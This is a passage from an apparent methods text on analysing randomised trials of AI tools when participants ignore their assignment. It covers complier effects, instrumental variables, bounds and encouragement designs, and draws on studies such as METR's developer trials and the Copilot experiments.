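Hussey and Hughes planned their own trial in a similar situation. Health officials in Washington state had already agreed to let patients with chlamydia or gonorrhoea take medicine home to their partners, because an earlier trial had shown that it worked. The open question was how much it would reduce infection across whole counties. The organisers planned to start the treatment in 24 county health districts in random order, six at a time, at six-month intervals. The last six would have waited a year and a half longer than the first for a treatment that officials already believed in. That delay is hard to defend if all the counties could have started together.

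## Analysing trials in which people ignore their assignment

Waitlists and staged introductions still require some people to work without AI for a while, and some of them won't. Suppose a company lets a random half of its software developers use AI and asks the other half not to. According to its logs, 95% of the first group use AI, but so do 40% of the second. Developers in the first group finish an average of 16.3 tasks a week and those in the second finish 14.1, so the intention-to-treat effect is 2.2 tasks a week. This is a sound estimate of the effect of being allowed to use AI, but it understates the effect of AI itself because many developers in the second group used it too.

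The company doesn't know it, but its developers are of three kinds:

| | Share | Uses AI if allowed | Uses AI if asked not to | Tasks a week with AI | Tasks a week without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-users | 40% | Yes | Yes | 20 | 12 |
| Compliers | 55% | Yes | No | 14 | 10 |
| Never-users | 5% | No | No | 12 | 12 |

AI adds 8 tasks a week for always-users, 4 for compliers and none for never-users, an average of 5.4.

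### Two tempting mistakes

The company might ignore the assignment and compare everyone who used AI with everyone who didn't, which statisticians call an as-treated analysis. With 100 developers in each group, 135 used AI and averaged 17.6 tasks, while 65 did not and averaged 10.3. The gap of 7.2 is larger than the true average gain of 5.4 because most of the users are always-users, who would have finished more tasks than the compliers even without AI.

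The company could also do a per-protocol analysis, which drops everyone who ignored their assignment. This would remove the 5 developers who had permission to use AI and never did, and the 40 who used it after agreeing not to. The averages for the remaining developers in each group are 16.5 and 10.2, a gap of 6.4. But the groups are no longer alike, because always-users make up 40 of the 95 developers left in the group with permission and none of the 60 left in the group without it.

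As-treated and per-protocol analyses can both find a benefit when there is none. Suppose AI helps nobody, and always-users finish 15 tasks a week while everyone else finishes 10. The two groups as assigned both average 12, so the intention-to-treat analysis correctly shows no effect. The as-treated analysis shows a gain of 3 tasks and the per-protocol analysis a gain of 2.1. Adding participants would not correct these errors and would make the company more confident in the wrong answer. If always-users had instead turned to AI because they had fallen behind, both methods would make AI look harmful.

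A few dropouts of this kind may distort the results only slightly. In the trial at 19 universities, two instructors randomly assigned to introduce their AI tools never did so. Li and colleagues excluded those instructors' classes from their ordinary regression but kept them in a second analysis, which used the original assignment as an instrumental variable. When 40% of a group ignores its assignment, only the second approach is defensible.

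### Recovering the effect of use

Economists had long used instrumental variables on the assumption that a treatment has the same effect on everyone. *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) proved what the method measures when effects differ. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996) set out the reasoning for trials in which people don't follow their assignment. The committee for the 2021 Nobel Prize in economics cited this work when it honoured Angrist and Imbens.

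They sort people by what each person would do under each assignment. Besides the three kinds in the table, there could be defiers, who use AI only if asked not to. Nobody can observe both of a person's choices, so the company can't say for certain who is a complier. But if there are no defiers, it can work out how many compliers there are. The 40% of people who used AI after being asked not to must be always-users, and the 5% of people with permission who didn't use it must be never-users. Random assignment makes the mix about the same in both groups, so the remaining 55% are compliers.

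The group averages are therefore:

AI allowed: 0.40 × 20 + 0.55 × 14 + 0.05 × 12 = 16.3

Asked not to use AI: 0.40 × 20 + 0.55 × 10 + 0.05 × 12 = 14.1

Always-users contribute the same amount to both lines, and so do never-users. When the company subtracts one line from the other, only the compliers are left: 0.55 × (14 − 10) = 2.2. The company never sees the 14 or the 10, but it knows the 2.2 and the 0.55, so it can calculate

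complier effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ difference in AI use = 2.2 ÷ (0.95 − 0.40) = 4 tasks a week

The same division works for published trials. In the Argentine trial by Cruces and colleagues, AI use differed between the groups by about 0.71. If that difference was the same at every level of education, the gains of 1.24 and 0.83 standard deviations from access to AI correspond to gains of about 1.7 and 1.2 from using it.

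METR's 19% slowdown is also an intention-to-treat effect, because Becker and colleagues let developers work without AI on any AI-allowed task. Suppose developers used AI on 85% of those tasks, and on 6% of the others, roughly the rate in the recordings. Dividing the regression coefficient of 0.174 by 0.79 gives 0.22, a slowdown of about 25% on the tasks where permission determined whether they used AI. The baseline for this estimate still includes a little AI, since developers could always use search engines that run partly on it.

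### What the division assumes

The calculation assumes that assignment changes AI use, and it depends on four other assumptions. Participants must be assigned to groups at random. Assignment must affect output only by changing AI use, so that an always-user finishes 20 tasks in either group. There must be no defiers, people who would use AI only if assigned not to. One participant's assignment must not affect another's output.

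Assigning people by coin flip satisfies the first assumption. Defiers are probably rare in AI trials, since few people would use AI only because someone had asked them not to. A small number would cause limited bias. If 60% of developers were compliers who gain 4 tasks and 5% were defiers who gain 8, the company would calculate a gain of (0.60 × 4 − 0.05 × 8) ÷ 0.55 = 3.6 tasks instead of 4. De Chaisemartin shows that a substantially weaker condition can replace the assumption that there are no defiers.

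The assumption is less plausible when the instrument is someone's judgement. Imbens and Angrist give the example of two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. Even if one official admits more people overall, each may admit some whom the other would reject. A company would have the same problem if it randomly assigned developers to a strict or a lenient team leader and used the assignment as its instrument. The strict leader might forbid AI for security work but allow it for tests, while the lenient one might do the reverse.

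Interference between participants is harder to rule out. A developer who works without AI may send her code to a colleague who reviews it with AI, or may wait longer for a review because colleagues with AI are submitting more code. *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) cites a job-training experiment in which the number of people trained in a local labour market substantially changed the average effect. Assigning whole teams to the same condition would contain some of this interference.

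### How much AI counts as use?

The division treats AI use as yes-or-no, but people may respond to a ban by using AI less. Suppose always-users who are asked not to use AI still use it for half their work, and finish 16 tasks instead of 20. Then the second group's average falls to 12.5 and the intention-to-treat effect rises to 3.8.

If the company counts any use at all, the difference in use is still 0.55, so it calculates an effect of 3.8 ÷ 0.55 = 6.9. That is far above the compliers' true gain of 4, because the calculation counts the always-users' losses as part of the compliers' gain. Kelly and colleagues suggest an operational definition of use, such as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. Under that rule nobody in the second group counts as a user, so the difference is 0.95 and the effect is 4. But the compliers now include the former always-users, and the average gain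 from full use across this larger group is 5.7, so the estimate of 4 is much too low.

*Instrumental Variable methods to target Hypothetical Estimands with longitudinal repeated measures data* (2024) makes the same point about a drug trial, warning that the "no other effect" assumption depends heavily on how researchers define adherence. The company would do better to record the share of each person's work that involves AI. The average share is 0.95 in the first group and 0.20 in the second, a difference of 0.75, and dividing 3.8 by 0.75 gives 5.1. If using AI for half the work brings half the gain, 5.1 is the average gain from moving all of a person's work to AI, with more weight on people whose use changed more.

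Errors in the record also distort the estimate. If half of the always-users in the second group hid all their AI use, the company would think only 20% of that group had used AI and would calculate 2.2 ÷ 0.75 = 2.9.

### Larger samples and weak instruments

The complier effect is larger than the intention-to-treat effect but no more certain. With 200 developers in each group and a standard deviation of 10 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the intention-to-treat effect runs from 0.2 to 4.2. Dividing by 0.55 gives an interval for the complier effect of 0.4 to 7.6. *Towards personalized causal inference of medication response in mobile health* (2016) shows that a randomisation test for any effect is equivalent whether researchers use the original difference or the rescaled one. If the intention-to-treat effect is unclear, dividing it will not produce a clear complier effect.

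Disobedience therefore raises the number of participants a trial needs. In the variance formula that Imbens and Angrist derive, the link between assignment and use appears squared in the denominator. The required sample grows by 1 divided by the square of the difference in use. For a true gain of 4 tasks and an 80% chance of detecting it, the company would need about:

| Difference in AI use | Intention-to-treat effect | Developers in each group | Compared with full compliance |
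|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 98 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 2.2 | 324 | 3.3 times |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2,450 | 25 times |

METR's second trial had 57 developers, though it could compare many tasks from each of them.

An assignment that barely changes AI use is a weak instrument. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 95% of one group and 90% of the other would use AI. The true difference in use is 5 percentage points, but the observed difference could easily be anywhere from −2 to 12 by chance. If output were 1.5 tasks higher in the first group and use were 2 points higher, the company would divide 1.5 by 0.02 and calculate a gain of 75 tasks a week. If use were 1 point lower instead, it would divide by −0.01 and calculate a loss of 150.

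Weak instruments also magnify small biases. Suppose that being asked not to use AI annoys people so much that they each complete 0.3 fewer tasks a week. This adds 0.3 ÷ 0.55 = 0.5 tasks to the estimate if the difference in AI use between the groups is 0.55, but 6 tasks if it is 0.05. A larger sample would reduce the chance error but not this bias.

A safer way to calculate the uncertainty avoids the division. For each possible effect, the company subtracts that many tasks from every AI user's total and checks whether the groups still differ significantly. With an effect of 4, the first group's average becomes 16.3 − 0.95 × 4 = 12.5 and the second's becomes 14.1 − 0.40 × 4 = 12.5, so 4 is consistent with the data. The confidence interval contains every effect for which the groups don't differ significantly. With a very weak instrument, it may contain every plausible effect, which correctly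 reflects how little the trial showed.

### Whose effect is it?

The estimate of 4 tasks is the average gain for compliers, the people who use AI if allowed and stop if asked. Always-users gain twice as much in this example, but they contribute nothing to the estimate because they never work without AI during the trial. The company can tell from its second group that always-users finish 20 tasks a week with AI, and can then work out by subtraction that compliers finish 14 with AI and 10 without.

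Researchers can also estimate the compliers' characteristics. If 40% of developers are always-users, 5% are never-users and 55% are compliers, and if half of all developers are senior, along with 65% of always-users and 50% of never-users, then the senior share of compliers is (0.50 − 0.40 × 0.65 − 0.05 × 0.50) ÷ 0.55, or 39%. Readers can then judge how closely the compliers resemble the people a decision concerns.

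Some researchers doubt that the effect on compliers is worth knowing. The economist Angus Deaton, whom Imbens quotes, wrote that he found it "hard to make any sense of" this effect. Judea Pearl asked whether researchers study it because it interests them or because they can calculate it. Imbens largely accepts the second explanation. He compares the effect to the results of a medical trial that happened to enrol only men, which researchers should still report with the limitation stated. He concedes that compliers are a slightly worse case, because nobody can identify every one of them.

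That defence is reasonable for a single trial but weaker for a series of them. Suppose the 55% of developers who comply this year consist of 30% who gain 6 tasks from AI and 25% who gain 1.6, an average of 4. Next year AI improves, and everyone gains one more task. The 30% become always-users because they now find AI too useful to give up. The remaining compliers gain 2.6, so the complier effect falls from 4 to 2.6 even though AI has become more useful to everyone. A ministry that tracked this figure from year to year would wrongly conclude that AI had become less useful.

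The analysis can also change whose effect the estimate describes. Companies may ask a smaller share of senior staff than junior staff to work without AI, and they then have to adjust for seniority. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026) shows that the standard adjustment gives extra weight to groups in which the chance of assignment is close to 50%. Suppose a company asks half its juniors but only a tenth of its seniors to work without AI. If both groups have the same number of compliers, and AI adds 2 tasks for junior compliers and 6 for senior ones, the average effect among compliers is 4 tasks. The standard regression gives 3.1, because it weights juniors by 0.5 × 0.5 and seniors by 0.1 × 0.9.

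Słoczyński and colleagues tested this on data from Oregon, which held a lottery in 2008 for the chance to apply for public health insurance. With data on 23,441 people, three methods of adjustment all gave estimates of about one extra outpatient visit in six months due to insurance. Among the 58 people in three-person households, the estimates were 4.0, 2.8 and 2.3 extra visits. They chose this tiny sample as an illustration, but many AI trials are no bigger. They recommend subtracting the mean from each group indicator and adding its interaction with assignment to the regression, which restores the correct weights.

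### Does a ban on AI change anything besides AI use?

In a drug trial with a placebo, patients don't know which treatment they have, so assignment has few ways to affect them other than through the treatment itself. Imbens calls this "no other effect" assumption the most critical of the set, and notes that the design usually doesn't guarantee it outside such trials. A trial of Claude Code can't rely on a placebo to support the assumption, because developers would know whether they had the tool.

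The assumption may fail differently for each kind of participant. Compliers who are used to AI may become discouraged without it. One developer told METR that working by hand was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber. Kelly and colleagues warn that access to AI may raise motivation and effort, which researchers could mistake for an effect of the technology. If compliers who are asked to avoid AI put in less effort and complete half a task less per week, the estimate rises from 4 to 4.5. If they work harder to prove they can manage and complete half a task more, it falls to 3.5.

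Always-users in the second group may have to hide what they do. They might use a chatbot on their phones and retype its code, or settle for a weaker model than the one at work. If they finish one fewer task a week as a result, the intention-to-treat effect becomes 2.6 and the estimate 4.7. Never-users have the least reason to change their behaviour, but some still might. Researchers have used the American draft lottery of the Vietnam era as an instrument for military service. Imbens points out that some men who never served may have stayed in education or left the country to avoid the draft, so the lottery could have affected their later earnings.

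Whether lost morale counts as an error depends on the purpose of the estimate. A company thinking of banning AI would want to include it, while a researcher comparing having AI with never having had it would want to exclude it, because people don't miss a tool they have never used.

The data can sometimes show that the assumption is false. Suppose the share of developers who meet a weekly target is 30 percentage points higher in the group allowed AI, but the share who use AI is only 20 points higher. Even if every complier met the target only because of AI, AI use could explain only 20 of the 30 points, so chance or something else must explain the rest. Imbens describes a finer check based on developers who work without AI and meet the target. In the group allowed AI, these developers must be never-users, while in the other group they may also be compliers. Their share should therefore be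 no higher in the group allowed AI. Passing these checks is only weak evidence for the assumption, since a loss of half a task would go unnoticed in the examples above.

Records of effort are more informative. Kelly and colleagues recommend logging active and idle time and how often people revise their work. Researchers could also compare the groups on tasks where AI doesn't help, such as interviewing a customer in person. If people asked to avoid AI do worse on those tasks too, the ban is probably affecting their effort.

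Kelly and colleagues recommend reporting the intention-to-treat effect as the main result and the complier effect as a check on it. This works well when most people comply, because the intention-to-treat effect requires fewer assumptions. But when much of the control group uses AI, the intention-to-treat effect is easy to misread. If 95% of both groups used AI, it would be zero however useful AI was. Readers then need both effects and the difference in AI use between the groups.

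### Limits on the effect for everyone

The company may still want the average for all its developers. It lacks only two numbers: what always-users would finish without AI, and what never-users would finish with it. The economist Charles Manski's approach is to set each to its lowest and highest possible values. If nobody could finish fewer than 0 or more than 30 tasks a week, the limits are:

Lowest: 0.55 × 4 + 0.40 × (20 − 30) + 0.05 × (0 − 12) = −2.4

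Highest: 0.55 × 4 + 0.40 × (20 − 0) + 0.05 × (30 − 12) = 11.1

This range includes the true average of 5.4, but it also includes zero. The company can narrow it by assuming that AI never slows always-users down. They would then finish at most 20 tasks without AI, and the lower limit would rise to 1.6. That assumption could be wrong even though always-users insist on having AI, because METR's first trial showed that people may not notice when it slows them down.

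Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl worked out the tightest possible limits for outcomes with two values, such as meeting a target or missing it, without having to assume that there are no defiers. Suppose the company records this:

| | AI allowed | Asked not to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI and met the target | 74.5% | 36% |
| Used AI and missed it | 20.5% | 4% |
| Didn't use AI and met it | 3% | 30.5% |
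| Didn't use AI and missed it | 2% | 29.5% |

Permission raises the share who meet the target from 66.5% to 77.5%, and the complier effect is 11 ÷ 0.55 = 20 percentage points. Balke and Pearl give eight expressions for each limit, of which the tightest applies. For this table, they are:

Lowest: 0.745 + 0.295 − 1 = 0.04

Highest: 1 − 0.205 − 0.305 = 0.49

AI therefore raises the share of all developers who meet the target by between 4 and 49 percentage points. This range is also wide, but it excludes zero before allowing for chance error. It does so because nine in ten always-users meet the target with AI, so at most one in ten could do better without it.

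The width of either range depends on how many people ignore their assignment. Here always-users and never-users make up 45% of developers, so the limits are 45 points apart. Imbens recommends reporting the complier effect alongside such limits, because two trials can have the same limits even if only one of them shows a clear effect on anyone.

Even if everyone follows their assignment, some questions can only be answered with a range. Using METR's data on the first trial, Lijo (2026) calculated in *Counting the Bandages* that AI helped on between 3% and 82% of tasks. When each task is done only once, with or without AI, researchers can compare average times but can't tell which tasks would have gone faster under the other condition. If half the tasks in each group take one hour and half take two, AI may have changed nothing, or it may have halved the time for some tasks and doubled it for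 others.

### When results are missing

So far the company has known every developer's output. But in METR's second trial, developers left some AI-free tasks unfinished, so those tasks have no completion time. The economist David Lee published a method for handling such gaps in 2009. It assumes that assignment affects missing results in only one direction, which here means that a developer who would finish a task without AI would also finish it with AI.

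Suppose each group starts with ten tasks. Developers who may use AI finish all ten, in 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6 and 8 hours, an average of 3.4. The others finish eight, with an average of 4 hours. Comparing the averages gives a saving of 0.6 hours, but the AI group's ten tasks include about two that nobody would have finished without AI. Lee's method allows for this by removing either the longest two or the shortest two tasks from the AI group, which changes its average to 2.5 or 4 hours. For tasks that developers would finish either way, AI therefore saves between 0 and 1.5 hours. If people mostly abandon long tasks, the saving is nearer 1.5.

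Lee's method would also apply to the trial of the Medly tutor, where 72.3% of the tutor group and 66.8% of the other pupils took the final test. It would remove 7.6% of the tutor group's results ((72.3 − 66.8) ÷ 72.3). If marks followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7, which is only a guess, the gain of 2.56 marks would become a range from about 1.5 to 3.6. The missing tests alone would then be unlikely to explain the tutor's apparent benefit.

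The one-direction assumption can fail. A developer might abandon an AI-assisted task because they don't want to fix the AI's messy code, even though they would have finished the same task by hand. The method also gives no estimate for tasks that people would finish only with AI, and AI may matter most for those tasks.

### People and tasks that were never in the trial

All of these methods deal with randomly assigned participants who ignore their assignment or whose results are missing. They can't account for people who never enrolled or tasks that developers never submitted.

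Suppose the always-users refuse to join the company's trial, instead of joining and using AI regardless of their assignment. Of the remaining developers, 92% use AI when allowed and none use it when asked not to. The intention-to-treat effect is 3.7 tasks a week and the complier effect is still 4. Manski's limits narrow to between 2.7 and 5.2, because hardly anyone ignores the assignment. But the average gain across all the company's developers is 5.4, which is outside these limits, though it was inside the wider limits from the first trial. The new trial has no data on the developers who refused to join, so its results would be the same whether they gained 80 tasks a week or none.

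A researcher may therefore learn more by tolerating some AI use in the control group than by insisting on a promise not to use AI, which the most enthusiastic users won't make. Angrist and Imbens (1991) went further in *Sources of Identifying Information in Evaluation Models*, suggesting experiments in which researchers need not deny the treatment to anyone eligible.

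## Encouragement designs: randomising the offer and leaving the choice free

An encouragement design also lets everyone use AI. Researchers randomly choose who gets a free licence, a training session, a reminder or a subsidy, and people in both groups then use as much AI as they like. A developer who would refuse a trial that bans AI has no reason to refuse this one, hold back tasks or hide her use. The method suits anything that researchers can't reasonably forbid. Angrist and Imbens note in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects* that Powers and Swinton used it in 1984 to study whether preparing for the GRE, an American exam for graduate admissions, raised scores.

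Suppose a bank lets its 2,000 analysts use AI but makes them pay for it themselves. It randomly chooses 1,000 of them and offers each a free licence and an hour's help setting it up. Three months later, 70% of this group use AI, compared with 45% of the rest, and they average 21 reports a month, compared with 20. The offer therefore adds one report a month per analyst, which is the intention-to-treat effect. If the offer affects output only by changing AI use, the complier effect is 1 ÷ (0.70 − 0.45) = 4 reports a month for analysts who use AI because of the offer. To calculate the complier effect, the bank has to know how many people in each group use AI, and its logs won't include subscriptions that analysts pay for themselves.

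The 45% who would use AI anyway probably include people like the developers who wouldn't join METR's study. With an encouragement design, they join the study, but as always-users they don't contribute to the estimate of the complier effect.

### The flu-reminder study

Medical researchers have used this design when they could not ethically withhold a treatment. There was already good evidence that flu vaccine worked for some groups, so it was hard to justify leaving other high-risk patients unvaccinated for a trial. From 1978 to 1980, an American clinic instead randomly assigned half its doctors to receive a computer-generated reminder whenever a patient with an appointment was eligible for the vaccine. *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 2000) reanalysed the records of 2,893 patients from 1980, a severe flu year.

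| | Doctor got no reminder | Doctor got a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had a flu shot | 19.0% | 30.7% |
| Patients in hospital with respiratory problems that winter | 9.2% | 7.8% |

The simple ratio, 1.4 ÷ 11.7, gives 12 fewer hospitalisations per 100 compliers. A fuller model that adjusts for age and lung disease puts the reduction at 8.2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 6.8, so the true effect could easily be zero. Comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated patients would have been worse, because the vaccinated patients were older and more of them had chronic lung disease. The hospitalisation rates of the two groups were almost identical (8.4% and 8.5%).

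Both the ratio and the fuller model assume that a reminder could keep patients out of hospital only by getting them vaccinated. But a reminder might also lead a doctor to vaccinate earlier, prescribe something else or advise a patient on avoiding infection. Hirano and colleagues therefore dropped the assumption for patients who would have had the shot anyway. In this version, the reminder reduced hospitalisation by 5.3 points among those patients and by 3.7 among compliers. The vaccine can't explain the 5.3 points, because those patients would have had it either way. Both estimates are imprecise and depend on the model's details, but Hirano and colleagues concluded that the study provided extremely weak evidence that the vaccine worked.

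An AI trial could go wrong in the same way if the email offering a licence also implies that managers expect more output this quarter, because people who already use AI may then work harder too.

### Randomising before asking for consent

*A new design for randomized clinical trials* (Zelen, 1979) proposed assigning patients to two groups at random before speaking to them. One group receives the best standard treatment. Doctors offer the other group the experimental treatment, and anyone who declines gets the standard one. Researchers then compare the two groups as assigned, including the patients who declined. *Randomized consent designs for clinical trials* (1990) says the design appeals to doctors because they don't have to admit to a patient that they can't choose between treatments.

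The main ethical objection to Zelen's design is that patients in the standard group may never learn that they are in a trial, as in the American trials of the artificial lung. *What is Zelen's design?* calls the method probably unethical for most treatment trials, but mentions the artificial lung as an exception. *Should Zelen pre-randomised consent designs be used in some neonatal trials?* (1999) defends its use in that case for reasons similar to Ware's.

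This objection is weaker for an encouragement trial of AI, because the people who hear nothing can still use AI. But they have a legitimate complaint if their employer analyses their work for research without telling them. A company can tell all its staff that it is studying how they work and will offer some of them extra support.

*Zelen design clinical trials* considers the method good for measuring what happens when a health service promotes a treatment, but poor for measuring whether the treatment itself works. Likewise, the bank can measure the effect of offering free licences more reliably than the effect of using AI.

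### A coding assistant at three companies, 2022 to 2023

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials tested a now outdated version of Copilot that completed code as a developer typed, and the first began before the release of ChatGPT. They also differed from a pure encouragement design because the companies withheld Copilot from the control groups until later.

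At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the invited developers signed up for Copilot in the first two weeks after an email about it. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%. The control group had heard nothing about the study, but by April its members knew about AI coding tools and were asking for Copilot, so the trial ended early. Accenture added a voluntary training session and asked managers to promote Copilot, and just over 60% of invited developers adopted it.

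| | Microsoft | Accenture | Third company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Encouragement | Emails | Emails, training and managers | Invitation only |
| Effect of use on completed pull requests | +27% | +18% | +54% |
| Standard error, in percentage points | 13 | 19 | 43 |

During the first 29 weeks of the Microsoft experiment, invited developers completed 3.9% more pull requests than the control group, with a standard error of 3.8 points. Most invited developers signed up late or never, so their average rate of use was only about 18 percentage points higher than the control group's. Dividing the 3.9% by that gap gives an estimated 22% increase in pull requests from using the tool, with a standard error of 22 points.

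To get the more precise estimates in the table, Cui and colleagues also used data from after the control groups got access, and gave most weight to the weeks when adoption differed most between the groups. Their combined estimate is a 26% increase, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%, and nearly two thirds of the weight comes from Microsoft. Accenture abandoned another experiment after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants, and including it would lower the estimate to 21%. Even with almost 5,000 developers, these trials were too imprecise to distinguish a small gain from a very large one. The effect on quality is also unclear. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code, but at Accenture the share of successful builds fell by 17%.

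The 26% applies to developers who tried Copilot because of the offer. They may have had more to gain than average if they were mostly junior staff who read all their email, or less if they wrote little code and had time to experiment. Comparisons that don't rely on the random offer give a gain of 8% at Microsoft, well below the randomised estimate, and 53% at Accenture, well above it. A company therefore can't assume that such comparisons always err in the same direction.

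### The AI tutor at the University of Maryland

In autumn 2025, the University of Maryland randomly assigned 30 instructors to teach with or without an AI tutor on their course website. The tutor used OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had selected, and its use was optional for students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues report on 2,379 undergraduates in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to the tutor. If grades follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, but this result is less statistically certain.

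Students with the tutor also participated 0.90 standard deviations less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes. About 74% of their requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11% were for practice or test preparation. These figures suggest that the tutor replaced some of the work through which students learn.

But the University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* adds that the results held even for students who had access to the tutor and never used it. This is unlikely to be because weaker students chose not to use it, since students with better school grades tended to use it less. Perhaps instructors with the tutor taught differently, or a few of them happened to mark more strictly, which matters with only 30 instructors. Whatever the reason, researchers should not divide these results by the share of students who used the tutor. If that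 share were 40%, the calculation would give −0.37 ÷ 0.4, a loss of more than 0.9 standard deviations per user, which would be misleading because non-users shared the loss. It is safer to read the 0.37 as the effect of adding this tutor to a course.

It is also not the effect of AI compared with no AI. All Maryland students could use TerpAI, a general chatbot described in the University of Maryland's *UMD-Owned Generative AI Tool Launched; Guidelines for AI Use Issued*, and nothing stopped them from using ChatGPT at home. A student who asked TerpAI for the same explanations would count in the group without the tutor.

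In the trial at 19 universities, Li and colleagues encouraged instructors to design whatever AI tools they thought would help their classes. They found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations and attribute the better result to that freedom. This is plausible, but Maryland's instructors also had some control, since they chose the materials and could set the tutor to guide students instead of answering directly. The outcomes also differed, with supervised exams in one trial and course grades in the other. An instructor who builds role-play exercises and practice questions with AI has also redesigned the course, so some of the gain may come from better teaching that would have worked without AI.

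### When nearly everyone already uses AI

An encouragement design works only if the offer changes what people do. At Microsoft, the gap in adoption between the treatment and control groups was about 42 percentage points after the reminders. By January 2024, when the control group also had access, the gap had fallen to under 12 points (75.6% against 64.0%). The sample a trial needs grows with the inverse square of this gap, so a comparison at that point would have needed about 13 times as many developers for the same precision.

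Suppose an offer leads half the people who don't yet use AI to start, and that using it adds 4 tasks to a weekly output with a standard deviation of 10.

| Use AI without the offer | Use AI with the offer | Gap, in percentage points | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 40 | 610 |
| 60% | 80% | 20 | 2,450 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 | 39,200 |
| 97% | 98.5% | 1.5 | 436,000 |

Even this is optimistic, because a licence is unlikely to persuade someone who has ignored free chatbots for three years. A company could limit the experiment to staff who don't use AI, and would then need about 390 people in each group. But if 97% of its staff already use AI, it would need 26,000 employees to fill both groups. The result would also apply only to the remaining non-users, who may dislike AI or do work it barely helps with, so it would be a poor guide to the effect on people who use AI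 all day.

### Encouraging heavier use

Even when almost everyone has tried a tool, few may use it much, so researchers could randomise encouragement to use it more. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report on a two-year school experiment with an AI tutor called Khanmigo. Almost every student (96%) tried it, but half of them sent it messages on no more than about one in three of their practice days.

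*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* reports that among pupils with the Medly tutor, each extra question answered was associated with 0.18 more marks on the final test. But comparing light and heavy users can't show how much practice helped, because keen pupils answer more questions and may do better anyway. Reminding a randomly chosen group of pupils to practise would help separate the effect of practice from that of keenness, if the reminders changed behaviour enough.

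*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard that can be. In two trials, young children used an AI reading platform either alone or with a human helper who kept them engaged but didn't teach reading. The helper raised use by about one minute a week in the first district and four in the second. The platform's provider says pupils need about 30 minutes a week to benefit. Reading scores did not improve. If they had, Robinson and colleagues could not have confidently credited the platform, because regular attention from an older person might itself help a child's reading.

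Even a successful trial of heavier use would produce a figure that is hard to interpret. Suppose reminders lead half of a company's developers, who had not used AI, to use it for one hour a week, and that hour adds 3 tasks. The other half go from 10 hours to 13, and each extra hour adds 0.2 tasks. On average, use rises by 2 hours and output by 1.8 tasks, so the ratio is 0.9 tasks per hour, which is neither group's actual gain. It is a weighted average, with three times the weight on the heavy users because their use rose three times as much. A reminder that increased use only among the heavy users would give 0.2 for the same tool. Multiplying 0.9 by 20 hours to estimate the value of heavy use would give 18 tasks, which the data don't support.

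Hours are also a poor unit of AI use. A developer might spend an hour typing questions to a chatbot, or 10 minutes briefing an agent that then works for an hour. Counting messages would be no better, since a skilled user may need fewer.

A company could instead give a random half of its chatbot users a licence for a coding agent and help setting it up, to encourage them to switch. The calculation is then simple again, because people either switch or don't. But the result measures only the gain from agents over chat.

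### When training teaches more than AI

Training can encourage people to use AI more skilfully, which may matter more than how often they use it. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigns people to a short programme, for example over three working days, on writing precise prompts and checking AI's output for errors and bias. The researchers then compare how well people perform tasks.

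Those lessons may also help people when they work without AI. Someone who learns to state a task precisely can give colleagues better instructions, and someone who learns to check claims may catch their own mistakes. Suppose training raises the share of staff who use agents by 20 percentage points, and agents add 4 tasks a week for the people the training persuades. That raises the group's average by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 tasks. If the training also makes everyone better organised, adding half a task each, the groups differ by 1.3 tasks, and dividing by the difference in uptake gives 1.3 ÷ 0.2 = 6.5 instead of 4. If the training moves only 5% of staff to agents, the ratio is (0.2 + 0.5) ÷ 0.05 = 14.

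To limit this error, researchers can give the other group a course of the same length on planning and checking work, with no mention of AI. Testing both groups on work without AI, as in the check for lost morale, would also help. A company that only wants to know whether the course is worth paying for can skip the ratio and report the 1.3 tasks.

### Encouraging use on particular tasks

Researchers can also randomise which tasks people do with AI, so that everyone gets some AI and provides their own comparison. In *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned each of 759 MBA students two of ten class sessions to prepare for by talking to a voice-based AI discussion partner. They found that this practice can increase participation in class. If practising with AI in week three also makes a student speak up more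 in week four, comparing the two weeks understates the benefit.

METR could use an encouragement design with developers by replacing its ban on AI with a suggestion to use it. For a random half of the tasks on a developer's list, a message would suggest giving the task to an agent first, but the developer could still use AI on any task. Developers would then have no need to leave tasks off the list to keep their access to AI. But if a task takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, a developer will use AI whether or not the message appears. The data would then include the task, but not a time without AI to compare it with.

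## Hidden AI use in the control group

If everyone in a trial is free to use AI, researchers may get very few results from work done without it. To compare work done with and without AI, they still have to ask some participants not to use it, and then find out whether they complied. Medical researchers have long dealt with contamination, in which a control group is exposed to the treatment, but with AI it can happen even when participants don't mean to break the rules.

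### How AI gets in

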